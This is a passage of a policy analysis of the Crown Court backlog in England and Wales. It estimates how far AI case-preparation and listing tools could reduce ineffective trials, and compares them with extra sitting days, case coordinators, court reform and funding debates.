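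Money was one of the limits until the government lifted the cap on sitting days this April. In April to June, the first quarter without the cap, the court listed 3% more trials than in an average quarter of 2025 but completed fewer cases overall. It may have spent more of its days on trials, which take far longer than guilty pleas. Staff may also have entered some results late, and courts cannot find extra judges and barristers quickly. One quarter is too short to show which of these matters most, but it suggests that lifting the cap will not raise completions by itself.

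Only some places are short of courtrooms and judges. The Ministry of Justice says courts can now transfer cases digitally to judges anywhere in the country. This should help with hearings that can take place by video, but a jury still needs a room to sit in, and the condition of the buildings limits how many rooms are available. The National Audit Office's *Ministry of Justice 2025-26* (2026), published on 3 December, warns that ageing buildings and overdue repairs make it harder to keep services running, and lists demand exceeding capacity in the courts and legal aid among the Ministry's main risks. The National Audit Office's *Ministry of Justice Overview* (2025) reports that in 2024–25 the Ministry used £695 million of capital funding, which normally pays for buildings and equipment, to support its running costs.

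AI cannot do much about a shortage of barristers either. If an assistant saves the defence barrister in the pub case two hours on Monday evening, the barrister still has to spend Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday in court. The extra time might let some barristers accept another case, or make criminal work more bearable and persuade a few to stay, but nobody appears to have measured either effect.

#### When faster preparation would help

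Suppose the pub trial is scheduled for March because no courtroom is free before then. If the prosecutor reads the file in three hours instead of six, the trial still takes place in March. The prosecutor gains three hours for other cases, but the backlog does not change.

Now suppose that in November the prosecutor learns from the assistant that the bartender missed the start of the fight. The prosecutor reviews the evidence again and either accepts a guilty plea to a lesser charge or drops the case. This frees three court days in March, early enough for the court to schedule other cases. Here the hours saved matter only because they let the prosecutor decide earlier.

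About 9,300 Crown Court trials cracked in 2025. If lawyers had resolved a tenth of those cases a month earlier, courts could have offered around 930 trial slots to other cases. The real gain would have been smaller because courts already list extra trials, expecting some to crack.

Assistants could also prevent some trials from being postponed because the prosecution is unprepared. This was the reason for about 10% of ineffective trials in the last quarter of 2025, which is equivalent to about 750 trials a year. If better preparation prevented a quarter of these postponements, nearly 190 more trials would go ahead each year, equal to 2% of the 9,536 extra completions in the first column of the table. Many of the postponements probably have causes that faster reading would not fix, such as a late laboratory report.

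### What fewer ineffective trials would add

The listing tool could have a larger effect, since it is meant to improve the use of courtrooms directly. In 2025, 25% of 30,101 trials, or about 7,530, were ineffective. If a quarter of these went ahead on their date, there would be about 1,880 more effective trials a year.

The court would have tried most of those 1,880 cases eventually, so the benefit is the second trial slot that each no longer needs, rather than 1,880 more completed cases. If the first slot was not wasted, the court gains nothing.

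| Assumption | Additional completed cases per year |
|---|---|
| A quarter of all ineffective trials go ahead, and every one of their original slots would have gone to waste | 1,880 |
| The same, but leaving out the 26% that were overlisted, because another trial was using the room | 1,390 |
| The same, but other cases would have filled half of the remaining slots | 700 |

The 26% comes from the last quarter of 2025, and the half in the last row is a guess. All three estimates also assume that each trial completes one case, that the court loses the whole slot when a trial falls through, and that it can find a judge, barristers and a ready case for the slot it gains. The second assumption is generous to the tools, because when a three-day trial collapses on a Monday morning, the court may have something else to hear by Tuesday. The estimates leave out trials that courts vacate before the day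 of the trial, where a tool might also help.

On these assumptions, the gain would supply 7% to 20% of the extra completions needed at the 2025 rate, or 14% to 38% at the slower rate of spring 2026. After three years, the backlog would be about 2,100 to 5,600 cases smaller than without the tools. That reduction is worth having, particularly if the software is cheap, but it is only 3% to 7% of a backlog of about 81,000.

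Cutting the ineffective trial rate by a quarter would be ambitious for software, but it would still leave the rate higher than it was a few years ago. The rate would fall from 25% to about 19%, compared with 14% to 16% between 2016 and 2019, when the courts had no AI listing tool. The rise since then is partly due to shortages of people such as prosecutors, which a better forecast could warn the court about but not fix.

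If the tool reduced overlisting, fewer witnesses would make a wasted journey, even if the court heard no more trials than before. These estimates do not include that benefit.

### How the other measures compare

Extra sitting days are the simplest way to complete more cases. If the Crown Court sits for about 110,000 days a year, roughly what ministers first announced for 2025/26, it completes about one case per sitting day. At that rate, the 9,536 extra completions would take around 9,200 more days. The true number would probably be higher, because guilty pleas lower the average time per case and the court would use many of the extra days for contested trials. By the same measure, the gain from fewer ineffective trials would equal about 670 to 1,800 sitting days. The listing tool would not need the new judges that 9,200 extra days would require.

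The new case coordinators would work with judges, prosecutors and defence lawyers to find and fix problems early, including many of the problems the AI tools would tackle. Their budget of up to £5 million is less than 0.2% of the £2.9 billion that courts and tribunals cost in 2025–26. A listing tool cannot phone the hospital about the missing medical report in the pub case, as a coordinator can, but it could show the coordinator which of several hundred cases to look at first. The coordinators and tools would probably work better together, though using both would make it harder to tell which had reduced delays. The Ministry of Justice gave no estimate of how many trials the coordinators would save.

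The Courts and Tribunals Bill would reduce the number of cases that reach the Crown Court. The government has dropped most of its plan for trials by a judge alone and kept it only for long, technical fraud and financial cases. But it still wants magistrates to be able to pass longer sentences and courts to have the final say on where either-way cases are heard, according to the Ministry of Justice. Each case that stays with the magistrates lowers the Crown Court backlog by one, just as a completed trial does. These would mostly be less serious cases, so the number of cases in the backlog would fall proportionally more than the work needed to clear it.

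Magistrates also have a growing backlog, with 380,230 open cases on 30 June 2026, about 15,300 more than six months earlier. The House of Commons Justice Committee was "not convinced" that they could cope with the extra work and called the target of 21,000 magistrates by 2029 unrealistic, according to Scottish Legal News' *Westminster's Justice Committee welcomes defeat of juryless trials*. The government replied that it was on track, having appointed 655 magistrates between April and June. At that pace it would appoint nearly 7,900 in three years. There were about 15,000 magistrates in 2025, so it would reach the target only if no more than about 1,900 left in that time.

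The committee also thought the government should have published firmer evidence of how much time judge-alone trials would save. The same criticism applies to the Crown Court AI tools, although if the tools did not work, they would be easier to abandon than a change in the law.

### Funding or technology

Leveson recommends substantial extra money for sitting days, court buildings and administrative staff, and he endorses the widespread adoption of AI tools because of their "significant efficiency gains". But he argues that money alone will not fix the system and could entrench its problems if the government spends it without changing how the courts work. On this view, some of the extra sitting days the government pays for will be wasted as long as a quarter of trials are ineffective.

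Yates agrees that the courts need more money but considers Leveson's hopes for AI close to utopian. Yates's main example is interpreting. Leveson suggests that AI translation may soon surpass human interpreters, although he cites evidence that current tools are 80% accurate for Spanish, 57% for Vietnamese and as low as 6% for some other languages. Yates also points out that courts have struggled to keep microphones and speakers working, and asks why they should do better with a more complex and less reliable technology.

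The point about microphones is the stronger one for the Crown Court tools, because a better AI model will not repair a court's equipment or records. If listing officers have slow computers and incomplete forms, the courts will get less out of the same software than its developers did. Accuracy scores soon go out of date because models improve quickly, and poor translation of a rare language reveals little about whether software can spot a missing certificate. Yates adds that "efficiency" can hide a choice between speed and fairness, as it would if a court met its targets by giving defendants less time with their lawyers.

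Ministers reply that they are not offering AI as a substitute for money. In October the Ministry of Justice said that no single measure could fix years of underinvestment, and promised long-term reform and record investment alongside greater efficiency. Sackman included AI for listing among the "levers" the government would use, along with virtual hearings and getting defendants to court on time. These statements answer the charge that the government relies on technology alone, but they do not give the expected contribution of each lever, so the public cannot tell whether ministers expect AI to remove 500 cases from the backlog or 15,000.

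The think tank Institute for Government's *Performance Tracker 2026* (2026) found that the Starmer government had made "fragile progress" on criminal justice, and that sustaining it would require further action and difficult political choices. New Law Journal reported that the Law Society's vice-president, Brett Dixon, welcomed the plan to study AI transcription of Crown Court hearings but urged caution and stressed the need for evaluation and oversight.

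The Ministry of Justice has to find savings of £356 million over the current spending review period and plans to get some of them from digital reform, according to the National Audit Office. Some of Leveson's recommendations on efficiency will also have to wait for the next spending review. These budget pressures could affect how courts use any time that AI tools save. If a tool saves a court office 1,000 hours a year, managers could use that time to prepare more cases or cut costs by leaving a vacancy unfilled. Both would count as productivity gains, but only preparing more cases could shorten the backlog.
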